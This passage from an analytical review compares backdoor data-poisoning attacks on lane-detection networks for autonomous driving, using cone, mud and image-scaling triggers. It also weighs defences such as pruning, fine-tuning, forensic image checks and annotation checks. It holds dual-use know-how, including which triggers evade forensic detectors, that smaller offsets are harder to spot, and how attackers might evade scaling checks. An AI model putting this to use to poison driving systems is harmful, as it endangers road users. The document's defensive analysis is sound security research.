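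ADNet was reported to be more robust than the other detectors because its attack success rate (ASR) on CULane was "over 16%" below its clean accuracy, but the gap in the paper's table is 15.87 points. The comparison also mixes two scales, because the average ASR includes disappearance attacks, whose success rate is not capped by clean accuracy.

The offset scores give a cleaner comparison. On CULane, ADNet placed 68.17% of its points on the false lanes and SCNN placed 68.69%, so the attack worked almost equally well on both. SCNN has no gap only because it detects lanes poorly on those roads. When Liao and colleagues split the images by lighting, ADNet scored slightly higher than SCNN with mud in normal light, 69.51% against 67.54%. Choosing ADNet over SCNN would improve lane detection on ordinary roads but would not reduce false lanes when the trigger appeared.

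ADNet's offset score was still lower than its clean accuracy would allow. Assuming a no-effect score between zero and 32%, ADNet's rescaled offset score is between 72% and 83%, while the other three detectors score at least 99%.

Teaching ADNet to shift the lanes was harder than teaching the other detectors, and the TuSimple results show that differences in clean accuracy don't fully explain this. Clean accuracy on TuSimple is between 92% and 97% for every detector, but ADNet's offset score was 72.07%, while no other detector scored below 91%. An attack with no effect would score 53%. Rescaled to account for this, ADNet's score is 44%, compared with 90% to 97% for the others. ADNet's higher accuracy does account for its contrast with SCNN on CULane.

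Although ADNet resisted the offset attack, DBALD made 89.24% of its lanes disappear on TuSimple, almost as many as LaneATT's. The rebuilt cone attack and BadLANE had removed only 53.24% and 59.17% of ADNet's lanes, compared with 88% to 94% on the other detectors. Since a better trigger overcame ADNet's partial resistance to lane removal, its resistance to the offset may not be reliable either.

Liao and colleagues do not explain why ADNet behaves differently, but its loss function may be the reason. Both ADNet and LaneATT use focal loss to learn whether a lane exists, but they use different losses for its position. LaneATT's loss grows with the distance between the predicted and annotated points, so a lane annotated 60 pixels away strongly affects training. ADNet's loss depends on how much two lanes overlap, and may level off once they are far apart. Compared with LaneATT, the few poisoned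 images would then have less influence on where ADNet draws lanes, but the same influence on whether it draws them. DBALD's scores on TuSimple fit this explanation well. The scores for the older triggers do not, because ADNet also kept more of its lanes than LaneATT did. Training ADNet with LaneATT's position loss on the same poisoned images would test the explanation directly.

ADNet may also need more poisoned examples. At the 10% poisoning rate, it had about 363 on TuSimple and at least 1,777 on CULane, where the offset worked better. Liao and colleagues varied the rate only for LaneATT and RESA. RESA's ASR on CULane was 68.23% at a 1% rate, rose to 76.86% at 10% and then stopped improving.

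### No ranking held

Every detector family in these tests could learn a backdoor, which supports Han and colleagues' claim that an attacker does not need to know the detector's design in advance. The evidence does not support ranking the families by vulnerability.

LaneATT's ranking changed most clearly with the attack. In 2022 it had the largest angle under the poison-annotation attack and the smallest under L2R. In the later tests on CULane, its average was practically tied with ADNet's for the lowest under BadLANE, but was the highest of the four detectors under DBALD. The dataset, poisoning rate and research team were the same in both cases, and only the attack differed.

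RESA comes closest to ranking consistently across studies. It had the highest offset score in 2024 and under DBALD on both datasets. However, RESA is also an accurate detector, which raises the maximum score it can reach. After rescaling to account for this, SCNN scores slightly higher than RESA on TuSimple. Han and colleagues did not test RESA.

A detector's architecture family does little to predict its result. LaneATT and ADNet are both anchor-based and had the same backbone, but their offset scores on TuSimple differ by almost 20 points. LaneATT is within three points of the two segmentation detectors. Details such as the loss function, how a detector proposes candidate lines, or how training images are cropped may matter more than the family.

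### Detectors without a published test

The seven detectors date from 2017 to 2023. None of the three papers tests CondLaneNet or CLRNet, two models from the same period that recent lane-detection papers still discuss. Liao and colleagues list keypoint detectors, which find individual points and group them into lanes, as a separate family but do not attack one.

Transformers are a more important omission. Many recent vision systems use these networks, in which an attention mechanism lets each part of the input draw on all the others. The DBALD project page *Lane Detection Overview* lists LSTR, a transformer that predicts the parameters of lane curves, as a mainstream approach, but the DBALD paper reports no attack on it. PolyLaneNet is the most similar model tested because it also predicts curves, but it processes the image differently. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published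 a backdoor test of a transformer-based lane detector.

Researchers have attacked transformers in online map construction, though only after training. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* covers MapTR, VAD (a driving network that plans its path using a map it builds) and models that combine cameras with lidar. Newer designs carry information from one frame to the next. *TwinIR* describes how StreamMapNet passes its map estimates forward and MapTracker keeps a memory of road elements, which can help a network reconstruct a line that an attacker has disturbed. A backdoor might overcome this if the false annotations were consistent over a whole sequence, but the memory might correct the error if the attacker had altered only single frames.

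3D lane detectors have no published backdoor test either. They output lane positions in metres, so an attacker would have to falsify positions in 3D space and keep them consistent with the slope of the ground. Work on 3D object detection suggests that this kind of output offers no protection by itself. In *Mirage* (unrelated to the mapping attack of the same name), Parsons and Li (2026) planted a backdoor in lidar detectors without changing any labels. Combining sensors may make the attack harder. *BadFusion* (2024) found that existing image triggers failed against networks that fuse camera and lidar data, because fusion left too few trigger pixels and made the pattern inconsistent. A trigger redesigned for fusion did resize the boxes around objects and make objects disappear from the detections.

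## 2022 to 2026: defences that were tried

The teams that built the attacks also ran the published tests of defences against them. They had good reason to try the standard defences but little reason to tune them to stop their own attacks. They also had few methods to choose from. Liao and colleagues used general image forensics because they knew of no backdoor detector designed for lane detection.

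### Defences that look for a class

Neural Cleanse and STRIP are two well-known defences for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network choose each class, and flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. STRIP lays clean images over a suspect image, one at a time. The predicted class keeps changing unless the suspect image contains a trigger that forces the same class each time. Han and colleagues tested neither defence, because lane detectors have no classes to search or compare.

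STRIP is poorly suited to detecting attacks that shift or turn the lanes. An offset backdoor moves each lane 60 pixels from its true position, so the output still depends on the road. If STRIP laid another road over the picture, the output would change whether or not a trigger was present. In a disappearance attack, however, the output is the same for every road because the detector reports no lanes. A developer could search for a small patch that removes all lanes, much as Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that makes a model predict a given class. No team tried this, although two trained disappearance backdoors.

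Researchers have adapted trigger-reconstruction methods to networks with continuous outputs. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that a defender cannot test every possible attack target, because there are infinitely many. It proposes reconstructing the trigger from typical features of a backdoored network's internal responses and outputs. *SecureGaze* (2025) does this for networks that estimate where a person is looking. In its demonstration, the trigger makes the network report one fixed direction. A lane-offset attack instead shifts the detected lane by a fixed amount, so a version of the defence for lane detection would probably have to search for that shift.

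Other defences were designed for object detectors, which are closely related to lane-detection networks. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) changes the background and foreground of each incoming image and measures how much the network's confidence in its detections varies. When the background changes, detections in triggered images stay unusually consistent. This might reveal missing lanes, but an offset backdoor can move a lane without changing the network's confidence in it. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) examines the raw predictions a finished model makes before discarding duplicates. The defender needs some clean images and must know how often each class of object appeared in training, but these frequencies are not very informative when the only class is "lane".

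As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have tested any of these newer methods on a lane detector. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, reviews task-specific defences for classification and object detection.

### Pruning

Pruning removes neurons, the small computing units of a network. Fine-Pruning, the version Han and colleagues cite, removes those with the weakest average response because the backdoor may depend on neurons that stay inactive until the trigger appears.

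Han and colleagues pruned a 1,024-neuron layer of SCNN, 50 neurons at a time. After the poison-annotation attack, removing 400 neurons lowered accuracy, the share of points that matched the true lanes, from 94.40% to 77.70% on clean images and from 70.47% to 63.35% on images with cones. If pruning had repaired the network, accuracy with cones would have risen towards the clean accuracy, but it never exceeded 70.66%. Results were similar for the clean-annotation attack, with clean accuracy falling from 87.88% to 59.21% and accuracy with cones from 69.56% to 52.62%.

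Accuracy on triggered images is a better measure of a repair than attack success rate (ASR), because a detector cannot raise its accuracy by failing to find lanes. Fine-Pruning prunes the network and then retrains it to recover lost accuracy, but the appendix has results only for the pruning.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* reports a similar test of LaneATT with the BadLANE backdoor and a 60-pixel offset. Zhang and colleagues pruned the backbone's last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons.

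| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.48% | 94.45% |
| 75 | 90.36% | 92.30% |
| 100 | 79.29% | 83.86% |
| 125 | 30.10% | 62.44% |
| 150 | 8.10% | 32.99% |
| 200 | 0% | 6.98% |

The backdoor kept its full strength after 75 neurons were removed. The attack success rate (ASR) was 105% on a scale where the estimated no-effect score of 53% counts as 0% and the clean accuracy of 90.36% counts as 100%. The difference from 100% is within the imprecision of the estimated no-effect score.

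The drop in ASR well below 53% in the last rows is not reliable evidence of progress, because the no-effect score applies only to a detector that still draws the true lanes, and this one was losing them. With 200 neurons removed, LaneATT presumably reported no lanes at all. With 125 removed, it matched more than twice as many points on triggered images as on clean ones. The mud may have made the damaged network more confident that a lane was present.

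Liao and colleagues pruned the same layer of LaneATT after training it on images containing mud generated by DBALD. Removing 50 neurons lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 74.19% to 73.67%. Removing 400 of the 512 lowered it to 15.87%, but clean accuracy fell from 74.20% to 21.19%. The detector could then hardly detect any lanes, so the low ASR is evidence that pruning damaged it, not that pruning removed the backdoor.

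Given these tests, simple pruning is unlikely to work. However, each team pruned only one layer, and neither LaneATT test includes a rule for choosing which neurons to remove. A method that identified the neurons responsible for the false lanes might do better.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning, which continues training a poisoned network on clean images, was a more effective defence than pruning. Its effect looks larger in the rescaled scores than in the published ones.

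Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a LaneATT model that carried the BadLANE backdoor, using a learning rate of 0.0001. The attack success rate fell by 3.45 points after 25 epochs (passes through the data) and by 7.41 points after 50. If it started at 94.45%, as in the pruning test, the rescaled score fell from 99% to 90% and then to 81%. The second 25 epochs reduced the attack's success at least as much as the first and the effect showed no sign of levelling off, so a longer run might have reduced it considerably more.

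For DBALD, 50 epochs of fine-tuning lowered LaneATT's ASR from 74.19% to 63.68%. How much strength the backdoor kept depends on the score a trigger with no effect would get on CULane, which nobody has measured directly. If that score is between zero and 32%, the backdoor kept between 75% and 86% of its strength. The white square and the blended corner picture both scored about 47% on this task, so the no-effect score may be higher, in which case the backdoor kept only about 61%. The tiny mud trigger's score of 32.15% is evidence against such a high value. All these figures assume that fine-tuning left clean accuracy unchanged, but neither team reports accuracy afterwards.

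The limited effect is expected, because clean images contain no trigger and the loss function therefore never penalises the network for drawing false lanes when one is present. Training on clean images removes the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to the network's weights.

Neither team says how many clean images it used. A developer with a large, trusted dataset could discard the poisoned detector and train a new one from scratch, so fine-tuning is most useful when the trusted set is small. A convincing test would have used a few hundred images and reported both scores at regular intervals.

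*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a defence meant to strengthen the training signal. The defender computes image changes that make the detector fail, uses them in place of the unknown trigger, and trains the network to give correct answers despite them. Unrelated predictions can weaken this signal, so the method concentrates on predictions for the object under attack. It covers backdoors that change an object's class or make it disappear. Lane disappearance is similar, but to counter a backdoor that shifts the detected lanes, the defender would have to search for image changes that move them. There is no sign that anyone has tried this method on a lane detector.

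### Searching for edited images

A developer can also look for poisoned images before training. Liao and colleagues ran three forensic detectors. UniDetection searches for inconsistencies using features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. LGrad uses a network's gradients to highlight local editing traces, and DIRE is designed for pictures made by diffusion models. The table gives the share of poisoned CULane images that each detector flagged. Some combinations are missing because Liao and colleagues considered those triggers easy for a person to see.

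| Forensic detector | Cone attack | BadLANE | DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDetection | 6.27% | 59.31% | 2.72% |
| LGrad | – | 9.17% | 1.76% |
| DIRE | – | – | 0.56% |

UniDetection is useful against BadLANE but not against DBALD. If it wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, which is consistent with its reported accuracy, it would be less likely to flag an image with DBALD's mud than a clean one. A developer would then find more poisoned images by checking a random sample than by checking the same number of flagged images.

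The comparison puts the forensic detectors at a slight disadvantage because they classified whole images, while DBALD inserts its trigger in a small area. Running them on small, overlapping crops of the road would be a stronger test, but more crops would also mean more false alarms.

Liao and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes both images and text, to find visual anomalies in a sample of 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. They give no false-alarm rate, and the task was a poor choice because a cone beside a road is not an anomaly. It would have been better to draw the annotated lanes on each image and ask the model whether they follow the painted lines. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

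*ODPure* (2026), a defence designed for object detectors, removes triggers from images instead of flagging them. It corrupts each image, reconstructs it with a diffusion model and selects a result. This takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, which is far too slow for a moving car, since a camera taking 20 frames a second would record 300 frames in that time. Cleaning TuSimple's 3,626 training images would take about 15 hours, and CULane's 88,880 about 15 days.

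Cleaning the training images with a diffusion model would not correct a false annotation. But if it erased the cone, the network could not learn to associate the cone with that annotation, and the poison would become ordinary annotation noise. The diffusion model might also redraw the lane lines, as DBALD's generator did before Liao and colleagues added a loss to protect them.

### Undoing the scaling trick

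Median filtering is a defence against the clean-annotation attack, in which a different road with cones appears only after the image shrinks. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window centred on it. In the invented block from the section on scaling, the attacker changed four pixels from 200 to 40. A 3 × 3 window centred on one of them contains four pixels of 40 and five of 200, so the middle value is 200 and the filter restores the original brightness.

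Han and colleagues tried a median filter on a single poisoned image, prepared for a fourfold reduction. They report that the filtered image still differed from the clean one and still contained the cones. This is strange because the attack depends on hiding the cones, and a median filter removes sparse changes. The cones should survive only if the attacker had altered much of the area around them, which an inspector would probably notice. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* likewise states that evading filters that repair pixels from their neighbours requires visible changes. Either the hidden picture was visible in the full-size image, or the filter did not suit it.

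Han and colleagues also found no significant difference between the histograms of the poisoned and filtered images, which is weak evidence that a histogram check would fail. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* did find that such a check missed small hidden triggers because they changed too few pixels, but better checks now exist.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* proposes one of these, which uses the regular spacing of the altered pixels. This spacing produces peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, and a developer who knows the detector's input size can calculate where they should be. For PolyLaneNet, whose input is 320 × 180 pixels, they would lie at multiples of 320 columns and 180 rows from the centre of the spectrum. Another check replaces the pixels that contribute most to the scaled image with values from their neighbours,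 then looks for a change in the result.

The frequency and spatial checks each caught 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture, as the lane attack does. For small local changes, the frequency check caught 90% and the spatial check at least 75%. Attackers who knew about the frequency check could evade it, but the spatial check still worked. These tests did not use lane images, and both checks depend on changes concentrated in a few pixels. LaneATT shrinks images by a factor of exactly two, at which every pixel matters about equally, so the results may not carry over. At that factor, however, a person should be able to see the hidden road.

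A simpler defence is to crop each training image at a random place before shrinking it. Han and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. If the developer removes two columns from the left of the invented block and still shrinks it by a factor of four, the scaling function reads a pair of columns that the attacker did not change, and the result is 200 instead of 40. Removing one column gives 120. The attacker cannot prepare for a crop chosen at random during training.

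Han and colleagues also consider choosing the scaling function at random, but say the attacker could prepare for all the common ones. They write that a more complicated function might stop the attack but would lose some image information. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that robust scaling may be incompatible with existing systems and that reconstructing pixels can degrade the image, and proposes detection instead.

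Smoothed scaling and area scaling only make the hidden road visible in the full-size image, so someone still has to inspect the image to notice it. They do nothing against the other three attacks, whose triggers are already in the full-size images.

### Checking the annotations

All four attacks depend on a mismatch between an image and its annotation, which is a much better clue to an attack than a cone or a patch of mud. The table gives the likely reach of four defences suited to lane detection. These are judgements, because the attack teams did not test any of the defences.

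| Defence | Cones, false annotation | Cones hidden by scaling | BadLANE | DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare annotations with full-size images | likely | unlikely | likely | likely |
| Compare annotations with shrunken images | likely | likely | likely | likely |
| Area scaling, plus a look at full-size images | no benefit from scaling | likely | no benefit from scaling | no benefit from scaling |
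| Add correctly annotated cones and mud | likely | likely | likely | likely |

The easiest check is to save a random sample of the shrunken images that the network receives and draw their annotations on top. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a person who viewed about 300 images would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, whatever the size of the dataset. If 20 of TuSimple's 3,626 images were poisoned, a person would need to view about 500 for the same chance, which would take less than three hours at 20 seconds per image.

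These chances assume that the person recognises a false annotation. A 60-pixel offset on an empty highway would be hard to miss, and missing annotations on a road with clearly painted lanes should be even easier to spot. On CULane, where annotators sometimes marked lines that nobody could see, the same offset might pass for an annotator's guess. An attacker could also choose a smaller offset. Zhang and colleagues found that the offset's size hardly affected the ASR, although a smaller one would be less dangerous. Straightened lane annotations would often go unnoticed because they nearly match the true lanes.

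A program can check every image instead of a sample. The developer trains a separate detector on trusted data, runs it on the new images and flags those where its output disagrees with the annotation. The comparison must leave out rows without a lane, because otherwise an image with a 60-pixel offset could appear to match on about half its rows. The comparison must also use the shrunken images, because in the clean-annotation attack the full-size images match their annotations.

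The separate detector must be independent of the supplier. A detector trained on the same poisoned dataset would draw the attacker's false lanes wherever the trigger appeared, and these would match the false annotations, so the check would find no error. Splitting the dataset in two and checking each half with a detector trained on the other half would fail for the same reason.

A detector trained on other roads will also make ordinary mistakes. On TuSimple, these should be rare enough for a person to review every flagged image. On CULane, even an unpoisoned LaneATT trained on the dataset reaches only 75.01% accuracy, so a strict threshold would flag too many images. A program could instead search for lanes that are all shifted the same distance in the same direction, because an offset produces that pattern, while ordinary mistakes differ from lane to lane. This search would be less useful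 against the 2022 attack, which may change only one boundary.

Outside computer vision, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, planted a backdoor in a network that prices financial derivatives. Their defence searches for inputs where the network's error is largest, and it can use a slower conventional solver as an independent source of correct prices. A surveyed map could similarly provide correct lane positions. Checking annotations against it would catch false ones without relying on another network, provided the developer knew the camera's position and geometry for each image. The map would be least reliable at roadworks, as it is when used in a moving car.

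### Harmless cones and mud

A developer who cannot find the poisoned images could try to outnumber them by adding cones and patches of mud to many trusted images while keeping the correct annotations. The training data would then contain the same objects with both true and false lanes.

Suppose that TuSimple contains 363 poisoned images with a 60-pixel offset, and the developer adds similar cones to 1,000 clean images. If the network cannot distinguish the two groups, a squared-distance loss would be lowest at the average offset, 60 × 363 / 1,363, or about 16 pixels. LaneATT's position loss uses absolute distance, so it is lowest at the median offset. The median is zero once the images with harmless cones outnumber the poisoned ones, so LaneATT should learn to ignore the cones.

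Ordinary driving data is not enough for this because it contains few cones and no mud, as Liao and colleagues found. The developer would have to add the objects with software or photograph real ones. The same images could also make fine-tuning more effective, because the loss would then penalise the network for responding to the trigger. They should also reduce accidental activations at roadworks and on muddy roads.

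The calculation fails if the network can distinguish the attacker's cones from the developer's. Han and colleagues used one upright and one fallen cone, so adding only upright cones might leave their backdoor intact. DBALD's filter selects triggers that look like each other and unlike harmless objects, which also helps the network tell the two groups apart. The developer would therefore need to vary the cones' shape, colour, size, position and method of insertion.

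The developer also has to guess which object is the trigger. Cones and mud are obvious guesses after the published attacks, but Liao and colleagues write that their method is not limited to these. A later attacker could use a tyre or a cardboard box.
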